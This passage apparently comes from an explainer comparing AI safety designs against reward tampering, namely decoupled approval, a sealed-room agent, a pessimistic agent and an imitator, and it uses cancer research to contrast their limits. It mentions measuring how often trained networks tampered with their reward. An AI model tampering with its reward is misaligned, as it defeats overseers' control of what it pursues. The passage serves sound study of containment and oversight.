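The first two designs restrict the agent's abilities the least, but they require the most from its engineers, who would have to write the reward function and read the agent's beliefs. If they could, the agent could plan any distance ahead and use methods nobody had thought of. Decoupled approval is the only design in the table whose creators trained neural networks with it and measured how often the networks tampered.

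Cohen and colleagues use cancer research as an example for the sealed room, and it also shows how the designs' drawbacks differ. The agent in the sealed room could study data from its operator and propose an entirely new treatment, which the operator could have tested outside. A pessimistic agent in a hospital might refuse to give the same treatment until a mentor had done so. An agent trained by decoupled approval would try it if the supervisor could see its merits in advance. An imitator would suggest it only if a human researcher might have.
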